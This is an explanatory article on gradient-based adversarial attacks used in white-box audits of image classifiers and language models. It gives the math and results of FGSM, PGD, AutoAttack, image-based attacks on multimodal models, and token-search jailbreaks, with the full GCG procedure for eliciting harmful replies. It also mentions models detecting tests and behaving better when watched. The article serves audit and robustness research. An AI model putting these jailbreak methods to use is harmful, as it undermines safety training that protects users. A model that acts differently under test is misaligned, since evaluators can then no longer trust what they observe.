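# Gradient-based adversarial attacks in white-box audits of AI models

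## What does access to weights and gradients add to an AI audit?

A gradient-based adversarial attack is a method for finding inputs that make an AI model fail. The person running it computes how a small change to the input would move the output towards a chosen failure, makes that change, and repeats. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently found an effective method of this kind in 2013. Security researchers first studied such attacks as a threat. Auditors now also use them as tests, since developers can still fix faults found before release.

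*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model, and the methods behind it, meet specific requirements. Its purpose is to identify risks and make the system less opaque. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) notes that an audit can examine a company's governance, the model itself, or the product built on the model. Gradient attacks belong to audits of the model.

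Auditors may work inside the company or come from outside. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to verify the safety and security claims of the leading developers, much as accountants verify financial statements. The argument over access matters because outsiders can examine only what the developer lets them examine.

### Weights, activations and gradients

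The audited models are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn input numbers into output numbers. The *weights* are the fixed numbers in the calculation, and a large language model has billions of them. The *activations* are the intermediate results for a particular input.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the one the developer wants. This is usually done by gradient descent, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as repeatedly nudging the weights downhill on the training error. An attacker uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, using a loss that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Here the *gradient* is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input number.

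Consider a toy model that classifies pictures with two pixels, whose brightnesses x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1. The model computes one activation, h = 2x₁ − x₂ (or zero, if that is negative), then a score, s = 3h − 2, and outputs "cat" if the score is above zero. Its weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. For the picture (0.8, 0.4), the activation is 1.2 and the score is 1.6, so the output is "cat".

An auditor wants to know whether a small change to the picture would flip the model's answer from "cat" to "not cat", and uses the model's score as the loss. The gradient at this picture is (6, −3), so the score rises by 6 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 3 per unit in the second. The auditor therefore darkens the first pixel by 0.2 and brightens the second by 0.2, which changes the picture from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6) and lowers the score to −0.2. The gradient let the auditor change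 the output to "not cat" in one step, without guessing.

Without the weights, the same auditor would have a harder time finding the gradient. If the model returns only "cat" or "not cat", the auditor learns almost nothing from a change that leaves the answer the same. An auditor who also sees the score can estimate the gradient by altering one input number at a time, which takes one extra query for each. That is easy for two pixels, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With the weights, the auditor can compute the score's rate of change for all of them in a single backward pass through the network, which takes a few times as much computation as running the model once.

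A language model's software first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and then replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector of numbers looked up in a table. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. If an auditor wants the answer to begin with the word "banana", a natural loss is the negative logarithm of that word's probability, which is 6.9 when the probability is 0.001 and 0.7 when it is 0.5. The gradient then shows how a small change to each number in each embedding would affect the loss. But a user can only enter tokens, and there is no token a tenth of the way from "dog" to "cat", so gradient attacks on text need extra steps that attacks on images do not.

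### Who can run which attack

Casper and colleagues take their terms for levels of access from software testing. *Black-box access* lets the auditor only send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. *White-box access* lets the auditor freely use the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). They also coin the term *de facto white-box access* for cases where auditors can run any white-box method on the model, for instance through a remote interface, but cannot copy its weights.

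Each level permits a different set of techniques. The grey-box column below assumes an auditor who sees output probabilities and no other internal information.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Transfer attacks, built on another model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Automated search without gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
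| Search guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient attacks, alone or combined with other methods | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attacks on activations | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row. On this account, an auditor can run all the same attacks if the weights stay on the developer's servers, but building an interface that supports them is a separate problem.

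Other writers define these categories differently, so an audit's label needs to be checked against the access the auditor actually had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies both fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and viewing activations as grey-box access. In its scheme, white-box access requires gradients and a free choice of loss function. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker knows, and its white-box attacker also knows the training data. Casper and colleagues put training data, code and documentation under "outside-the-box" access instead.

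Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that many outside evaluators could only query the model, sometimes with a view of its written reasoning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

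### Why a search gives only a lower bound

An auditor attacking a model cannot test every possible input, whatever their level of access. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such strings, and running a million tests a second for a year would cover about 3 × 10¹³ of them.

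Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the consequence in a form that applies to any attack. In slightly simplified notation, let B(x) measure how badly the model does on input x, and let N(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the test allows. The true risk is the average, over ordinary inputs, of the worst case in each set:

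R = E[ max B(x′), over all x′ in N(x) ]

An attack f does not compute that maximum. It returns one altered input, f(x), from the set, so what the auditor measures is

R̂(f) = E[ B(f(x)) ]

No member of a set can exceed the set's maximum, so R̂(f) ≤ R for every attack, good or bad. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between R and R̂(f) the model's "obscurity" to that attack. The auditor cannot compute this difference because R is unknown.

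A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, kept 75% accuracy under the attack its inventors had used, but Uesato and colleagues brought it below 10% with a stronger one. A second defence went from 75% to zero. The classifiers were equally vulnerable in both rounds of tests, and only the search for adversarial inputs had improved. Several of the defences failed against attacks that estimated gradients from repeated queries instead of using exact ones, so the auditor with the most access does not automatically have the best attack.

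A lower bound on a model's worst behaviour is also an upper bound on its robustness. The literature uses both terms, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the second. Bounding the worst behaviour from above requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind can succeed. The certificates in that paper do not cover attacks that insert or delete text, and they do not certify a whole deployed system. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly concludes that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do.

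If an attack finds an input that makes the model fail, that proves the model can fail this way, and anyone with the same model can check it. Finding no such input is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the attack would have found one if it did.

### Four claims about white-box attacks

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should search with the best tools available, and that these tools need white-box access. Their paper is a survey with no experiments of its own, and its examples date from 2024 and earlier, when the main targets were GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Its four claims about attacks are best read as hypotheses to test with later measurements.

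The first claim is that white-box attacks are stronger because a gradient shows which direction to change the input, while other methods have to try many. The evidence is best for images, where gradient attacks dominate. The evidence for text was still weaker in 2024. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive with white-box ones for attacking language models, and that some of the most effective attacks came from people writing prompts by hand or guiding a program that wrote them.

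The paper's second claim is that white-box attacks take less effort, because many black-box attacks are indirect versions of them. Some black-box attacks use repeated queries to estimate a gradient that could be computed exactly from the weights. Others are transfer attacks, in which the attacker runs a white-box attack on an open model and tries the result on the closed one, a method that had worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. White-box access does save effort, but the saving is easy to overstate. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, far fewer than one for each number in the input.

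Third, white-box attacks find different kinds of failures from black-box attacks. Black-box methods for language models tend to produce prompts that read as ordinary language, whereas gradient search produces strings that look like gibberish to a person. Nobody would think to type these strings, and a black-box search would be very unlikely to find them. This holds even if the first claim is false for text. Two equally strong searches that find different faults will find more together than either would alone, and an auditor can also start one from the results of the other.

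The fourth claim is that resistance to white-box attacks gives more assurance. This follows from the lower-bound argument if effort is unlimited. The white-box columns of the table contain every technique in the black-box column and several more, so the worst failure found with white-box access would then be at least as bad as the worst found without it. But audits have limited effort, and auditors may spend a week on gradient attacks that work poorly on the model when they could have tried prompts that might have worked. Only head-to-head comparisons can show how often this happens.

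### Models that users can only query

Casper and colleagues say that white-box audits are more useful than black-box audits for finding problems, even in a system that its developer will deploy only as a black box. They reject the objection that a developer might raise, that a black-box test is more realistic for such a system because its users will have only black-box access.

For attacks on the input, the reasoning seems sound to the extent that the first three claims hold. Gradients help the auditor find a string that makes the model fail, but anyone can enter that string without them. An outsider may find the same string by transferring an attack from an open model, or by luck over far more queries than an auditor can send in a week. NIST gives a similar reason for studying white-box attacks, which is to test a system against worst-case adversaries.

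Attacks on embeddings and activations are harder to justify this way, because no user of a closed model can carry them out. The argument for them is that they provide a margin of safety, which Che and colleagues compare to designing buildings to withstand loads several times greater than expected. Casper and colleagues add that failures can be easier to find inside the model than through its inputs, and cite work on image models in which robustness to internal attacks accompanied robustness to ordinary ones. However, an audit that uses internal attacks may mark a model down for failures that no prompt could trigger. How informative these attacks are depends on how well they predict the results of real prompts.

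A newer argument for access concerns models' ability to recognize tests, rather than the strength of attacks. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and may behave better when they detect a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this, for example by altering activations during a test, as evaluators did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

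Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum but also see merits in it. It exposes less of the developer's property, works the same way whatever is inside the system, and gives results that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. They leave open which situations call for more access.

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage, planted a known relationship in some of them, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for it by running code. Astra recovered the relationship in all 27 runs where it had the weights. It also succeeded in all 12 runs where it had only the networks' predictions, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. The ability to compute mattered, but access to the weights did not measurably improve the results.

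That result is evidence against any general rule that more access means a better audit, but it is less relevant to adversarial attacks. The networks had at most 20 inputs, and the planted relationships affected predictions for a broad range of patients, so well-chosen queries were bound to reveal them. But a failure that depends on one particular string among 10¹⁰⁰ does not show up in a sample of ordinary outputs.

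## How does a gradient lead to a failing input?

Images are the simplest case because brightness can change by any small amount, so an auditor can follow the gradient directly. The auditor first chooses a loss L(x) for picture x and a limit on how much the picture may change. The limit is usually a number ε, the most that any one brightness value may rise or fall. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so on a scale from 0 to 1 adjacent levels are 1/255 apart, and ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels, which people can hardly see.

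### A single signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a one-step attack by treating the model as if it were linear close to the picture. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, and let δ be the change to the picture. For a small change,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the auditor can choose each of them separately. If gᵢ is positive, its term is lowest when δᵢ = −ε, and if gᵢ is negative, when δᵢ = +ε. Only the sign of gᵢ affects the choice. The best change is therefore

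δ = −ε · sign(g)

and it lowers the loss by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. Their version has a plus sign, because they raise the training loss instead of lowering a loss of the attacker's own. The change to the two-pixel picture earlier was an instance of this attack with ε = 0.2, and it lowered the score by 0.2 × (6 + 3) = 1.8.

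That took a visible change to both pixels. A photograph has many more input numbers, and this makes the attack much stronger. Suppose a linear classifier takes colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Its score is a weighted sum of all n = 150,528 brightness values, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the output is "cat" if the score is above zero. Let ε be 1/255, the smallest change that an image file can record. The signed step makes all the contributions push the same way, so the score falls by

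ε × 0.01 × n ≈ 5.9

If the auditor tosses a coin for each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel. The expected change is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

ε × 0.01 × √n ≈ 0.015

The signed step moves the score √n, or about 388, times as far as a typical random change of the same size. A photograph with a score of 3 would no longer be classified as a "cat" after the signed step, even though no brightness value had changed by more than one level. A typical random change would have to alter every value by 388 levels to move the score as far, and an image file has only 256 levels.

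Goodfellow and colleagues use this argument to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. The limit on the change to each input stays the same, but the combined effect of the changes grows with the number of inputs. For a truly linear model, the method gives the worst possible change within the limit. They tried it with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of the ordinary digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones.

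They also found that random noise is a poor substitute for the gradient in training. A small neural network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of pictures altered using the gradient. A network of the same kind trained with random changes of ±ε to every pixel still misclassified 86.2%, while one trained on gradient-altered pictures misclassified 17.9%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear. Many consist of linear pieces joined together, and the gradient is constant only within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation and found that a picture and its altered version lie on different pieces. It also found more non-linearity in the direction of the signed step than in random directions. The signed step still fools many networks, but the gradient at the starting point becomes a worse guide the further the picture moves.

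### Many short steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. If the attacker is lowering the loss, as above, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

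Here ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient at the current picture, α is the length of the step, and Π is projection, which moves a picture that exceeds the limit back to the nearest allowed one. When the limit is ε on each value, projection clips each value to within ε of its original. If ε = 8/255, a value that began at 0.50 must stay between 0.469 and 0.531, so if a step takes it to 0.54, clipping returns it to 0.531. The auditor usually starts at a random point within the limit, because different starting points can lead to different failures. The auditor may also repeat the attack from several such points and keep the worst result.

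Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial inputs to make it resistant, then tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly. With ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% after a single signed step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

Restarts also helped. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, another of their networks kept 93.2% accuracy under an attack of 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20. An auditor who stopped after the first search would have missed more than a third of the errors the longer one found.

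"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 starting points on a few images and reaching similar final losses each time. The paper conjectures that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the paper's own CIFAR-10 network. One version had a published accuracy of 47.0% under attack, which stronger attacks later reduced to 44.0%. PGD with its usual settings proved much less reliable against other researchers' defences.

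### Searching without the weights

As with the two-pixel picture, an auditor who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by raising one brightness value at a time by a small amount h:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h in position i) − L(x) ) / h

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 150,529 queries, including one on the original picture. With the weights, it takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that a backward pass typically takes twice as many arithmetic operations as a forward pass, though the ratio can range from one to three. Its measurements support the typical figure.

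An exact gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, about 50,000 times less than the estimate does. Twenty steps of PGD would take the equivalent of 60 forward passes with access to the weights and about three million queries without it. The gap is probably wider, because Epoch AI's figures are for training, where the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights, which an attacker can skip.

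In practice, attackers without the weights use methods that reduce the number of queries. Some estimate a rough gradient from a limited number of random changes, or change whole blocks of pixels together. Others transfer an attack from another model, which requires no queries but makes the attack weaker. Seven-step PGD left the CIFAR-10 network with 50.0% accuracy when Mądry and colleagues used its own gradients, and 64.2% when they used those of a separately trained copy. With gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary pictures, accuracy was 86.0%, hardly lower than with no attack.

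*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes, raising or lowering each colour in a stripe by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour within it to +ε or −ε from the original, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the loss falls and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

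The literature calls this a black-box attack, but it needs the model's output scores, so it requires grey-box access in Casper and colleagues' terms.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on ResNet-50, an undefended image classifier, using photographs from ImageNet and ε = 0.05. The attack always succeeded within the limit of 10,000 queries, and took 73 on average. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, took 727 on average and failed on 1.4% of the pictures. Both averages are far below 150,529 queries. An attacker needs only a picture that fails, not an accurate gradient. An undefended classifier seems to have so many such pictures that a crude search soon finds one.

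### Several attacks on the same models

Classifiers trained to resist attack are harder to fool. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined three gradient attacks and Square Attack into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new defence. They ran all four attacks on the same 49 defended models.

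Two of the gradient attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with long steps, and when progress stalls, they halve the step length and resume from the best picture so far. The two versions use different losses. One raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This attack can fail when a model is extremely confident. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100, for example, would not change its answers, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradients are useless to an attacker although failing inputs still exist.

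The other version avoids the problem by raising a ratio of scores:

−(z_correct − z_best other) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

Here z is the model's score for a class. Multiplying every score by 100 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the ratio stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time, and it tries nine wrong classes. The remaining gradient attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer.

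The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that five of the defended models kept under each attack.

| Model and limit | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-10 model A, ε = 8/255 | 89.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 model B, ε = 8/255 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
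| CIFAR-10 model C, ε = 0.031 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |

The advantage of gradients is clearest on ImageNet. The cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy by 32 points in 100 steps, which take about as much computation as 300 forward passes. Square Attack lowered it by 17 points using up to 5,000 queries. The gradient attack thus lowered accuracy about twice as much with roughly 6% of the computation.

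The order is reversed on MNIST, where Square Attack beat every gradient attack on eight of the nine models. On the ninth, it tied with the best gradient attack, and both reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

An auditor who relies on one attack can miss a model's failures, as models B and C show. Model B loses almost no accuracy under one version of PGD and all of it under the other, while FAB found no failing inputs for model C. AutoAttack counts a picture as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Because the attacks succeed on different pictures, the combined accuracy can be lower than under the best single attack, as it is for model C.

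Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 models were less accurate than the defences' inventors had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defended models. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, so an auditor who runs no other attacks may still overestimate a model's robustness.

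### Attacking a language model through an image

Many language models now accept pictures. Usually, a network called a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a connecting layer converts these into the same kind of vectors as token embeddings. The language model then processes them together with the text. Every stage from the pixels to the output probabilities is continuous, so an auditor can compute the gradient of a language-model loss with respect to each pixel and run PGD as before.

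In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared this route with attacks on text. They tried to make a model begin its reply with a short toxic phrase. They first tested Vicuna, an open chat model tuned to avoid harmful output, using two published methods that search over tokens with gradients. The better method succeeded in 8% of cases when it could change up to 30 tokens.

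The low success rate on Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues used brute force on an older model, GPT-2, to construct puzzles that certainly had a solution. The better attack solved only 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. So the attacks' failures on Vicuna were poor evidence that it was robust.

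They then attacked four versions of open models through the image input, starting from random noise and running PGD for up to 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all four. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so nearly the same language model that had resisted the text attacks failed once the attacker could change the pixels of an image.

A likely reason is that an attacker using text can choose only from a fixed list of embeddings, while a picture can produce vectors that match no token. However, the test made the attack easier by setting no effective limit on how much the picture could change, although the changes turned out to be small.

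Researchers have since come to attack such models mainly through images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on attacks and weaknesses, 58 of which involve images or video. Only 16 of the 65 assume white-box access throughout, while 36 assume black-box access.

Carlini and colleagues optimised a new picture for each case, but one picture can work for many prompts. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, used gradients through the whole model to make such a picture. The attack's success rate on a set of harmful requests reached 93% on some models. They also optimised pictures on several models at once and report that these also worked on models they had not used for this.

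Attacks still work under a strict limit on how much each pixel can change. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an open model with about seven billion parameters in its language part. With a pixel limit of ε = 8/255, one gradient attack reduced its average accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.6% to 12.5%, and a stronger series of attacks reduced it to zero. Attacks aimed at producing a particular false caption succeeded close to 100% of the time when allowed 10,000 steps.

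Replacing the vision encoder with one trained on adversarial inputs raised accuracy under the stronger attacks considerably, to 26%. Further adversarial training of the rest of the model raised it to 30%. The weakness therefore lies largely in the encoder, though much of it remained after both changes.

An attacker may be able to fool a vision language model using only its image encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, computed gradients through the encoder alone, which held 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models they attacked. Their loss was the distance between the encoder's vectors for the altered picture and those for a chosen target picture. In one example, an altered photograph of a tank still looked like a tank to a person, but the model described it as an ambulance.

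Attacks that only had to make the description wrong succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Attacks that had to produce the description of a randomly chosen picture succeeded between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the model and the limit. A separate language model judged whether the descriptions matched.

The targeted attack succeeded least often on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, which Zini and colleagues call highly robust to it. But each attack ran for only 50 steps and never used the language model's loss. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.20 did not increase the success rate on Phi, even though the larger limit allows all the same pictures and many more. A stronger search might well do better, as it did on the defended classifiers.

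## How are gradients used to search over text?

Gradient descent does not work directly on text, because a small step from one token's embedding almost never lands on another token's embedding. The nearest token is usually still the original one, so rounding to it undoes the step. A longer step may reach a different token, but the gradient may no longer be accurate that far away.

Text also has no natural counterpart to ε. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that adding the word "not" changes a sentence by one token but can reverse its meaning. Attacks on chat models usually avoid this problem by leaving the user's request unchanged and adding a *suffix*, a short run of tokens that the attack can change. The allowed set is then every suffix of a given length.

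### Estimating the effect of a swap

Auditors usually get around the first problem by writing each token as a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the auditor can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector. That gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those not in the prompt.

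Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used these entries to estimate what a swap would do. If token b replaces token a at position i, the entry for a falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1, so

change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a)

In terms of embeddings, the same estimate is

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ

where e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings and gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimate for every swap at every position. Testing each swap exactly would take about 640,000 forward passes for a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000.

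HotFlip's main target was a news classifier that read text one character at a time. The attack could alter up to 10% of a story's characters, and kept the ten most promising sequences of changes as it searched. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. In one case, changing a single letter in a story about a South African township changed the classifier's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. When HotFlip instead changed one or two whole words in a film review, under rules meant to preserve the review's meaning, it fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right.

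To find out what language models know, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added a few "trigger" tokens to fill-in-the-blank questions. At each step, their method, *AutoPrompt*, takes one trigger position and uses the gradient estimate only to shortlist the k most promising tokens for it. It then runs the model with each one in place and keeps the best.

With the resulting triggers, the model RoBERTa correctly labelled 91.4% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. For BERT, an older model, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best triggers were strings of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to try. Shin and colleagues say that prompting gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge, for the same reason that an attack gives a lower bound on its failures.

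### Why candidates need exact scores

A toy example shows why AutoPrompt runs the model on its shortlist instead of trusting the estimates. Suppose that the prompt is "Name a fruit", followed by one token that the auditor can change, which is currently "chair". As in the earlier example, the auditor wants the reply to begin with "banana", and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that word's probability. Each embedding has only two numbers, u and v, and the loss happens to be

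L = 1 + (u − 1)² + (v − 1)²

The embedding of "chair" is (0, 0), so the loss is 3 and the probability of "banana" is e⁻³, or 5%. The gradient there is (−2, −2). The auditor considers three replacements.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Actual probability of "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ripe | (2, −0.5) | 0 | 4.25 | 1.4% |
| tropical | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 22% |
| yellow | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 2.25 | 11% |

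The gradient ranks "ripe" first. Its estimated loss is 3 − 2 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, which would make "banana" certain, but the swap actually makes "banana" less likely. The swap with the lowest exact loss is "tropical". The estimate for "ripe" is wrong because its embedding is far from that of "chair", and the slope of the loss changes in between. In an image attack, the auditor could take shorter steps, but the distance between two tokens is fixed.

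### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The auditor first chooses a target text of H tokens, t₁ to t_H, with which the reply should begin. If x is the prompt including the suffix, the loss is

L(x) = −[ log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁) ]

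Each term is the log-probability of one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin its reply with the target. Computing the loss takes only one forward pass, because the attack feeds in the target text instead of having the model generate a reply.

With its standard settings, GCG works as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens, such as exclamation marks.
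2. Compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors at all 20 positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Choose 512 of these swaps at random. Each produces a new suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
5. Run the model on all 512 new suffixes and compute their exact losses.
6. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and go back to step 2.

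The attack repeats this 500 times, which makes 256,000 exact evaluations. If a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, the whole run is equivalent to about 257,500 forward passes, and the 500 gradients make up less than 1% of that. By the same measure, 20 steps of PGD on an image are equivalent to 60 forward passes. The loss can rise from one step to the next, because the best of the 512 candidates may be worse than the suffix it replaces.

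GCG is very similar to AutoPrompt, except that it considers swaps at every position in each step, while AutoPrompt picks a position first. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same number of evaluations. When the model had to output an exact string, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. The gap was much smaller when any attempt to comply with a request counted as success. GCG then succeeded in 99% of cases on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2, compared with 95% and 45% for AutoPrompt.

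The same procedure can produce a *universal attack*, a single suffix that works across many prompts. To do this, GCG adds up the gradients and losses for several prompts, and brings in a new prompt only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix optimised on 25 requests to Llama 2 also worked on 84% of 100 new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. These comparisons are with other gradient methods, not with black-box attacks.

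GCG can work with a poor gradient because it makes its final choice by exact evaluation. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) skipped the backward pass and used a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's activations. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GCG's success rate against Qwen2.5-3B was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones. Against Llama 2, the rates were 19.4% and 17.2%. Random suffixes succeeded 5.9% of the time against Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% against Llama 2.

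Predicted gradients worked poorly in an attack that did not check them. In a ten-step PGD attack on Qwen2.5-3B's embeddings, which followed the gradient without scoring any alternatives, the success rate fell from 72.1% with exact gradients to 18.7% with predicted ones. Exact scoring seems to have made GCG tolerant of prediction errors.

Ciosek and colleagues report that predicting the gradient let GCG process 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts in the same time. That gain would not carry over to the standard settings, where the gradient is a small part of the computation. Their exact-gradient runs took roughly ten seconds per prompt, which is far too short for 256,000 evaluations, so they must have used a much shorter search.

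### Blending tokens

Another approach is to make the choice of token continuous, follow the gradient as in an image attack, and return to real tokens at the end. Guo and colleagues did this in GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack. At each position, the attack gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings:

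e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V

A small change to the weights now makes a small change to the input, so ordinary gradient descent works. But a blend of tokens is still not a token. GBDA therefore optimises a table of scores Θ from which it can draw text at random. During the search, it draws weights that are close to one-hot but still differentiable:

πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + noiseⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((Θₖ + noiseₖ)/T)

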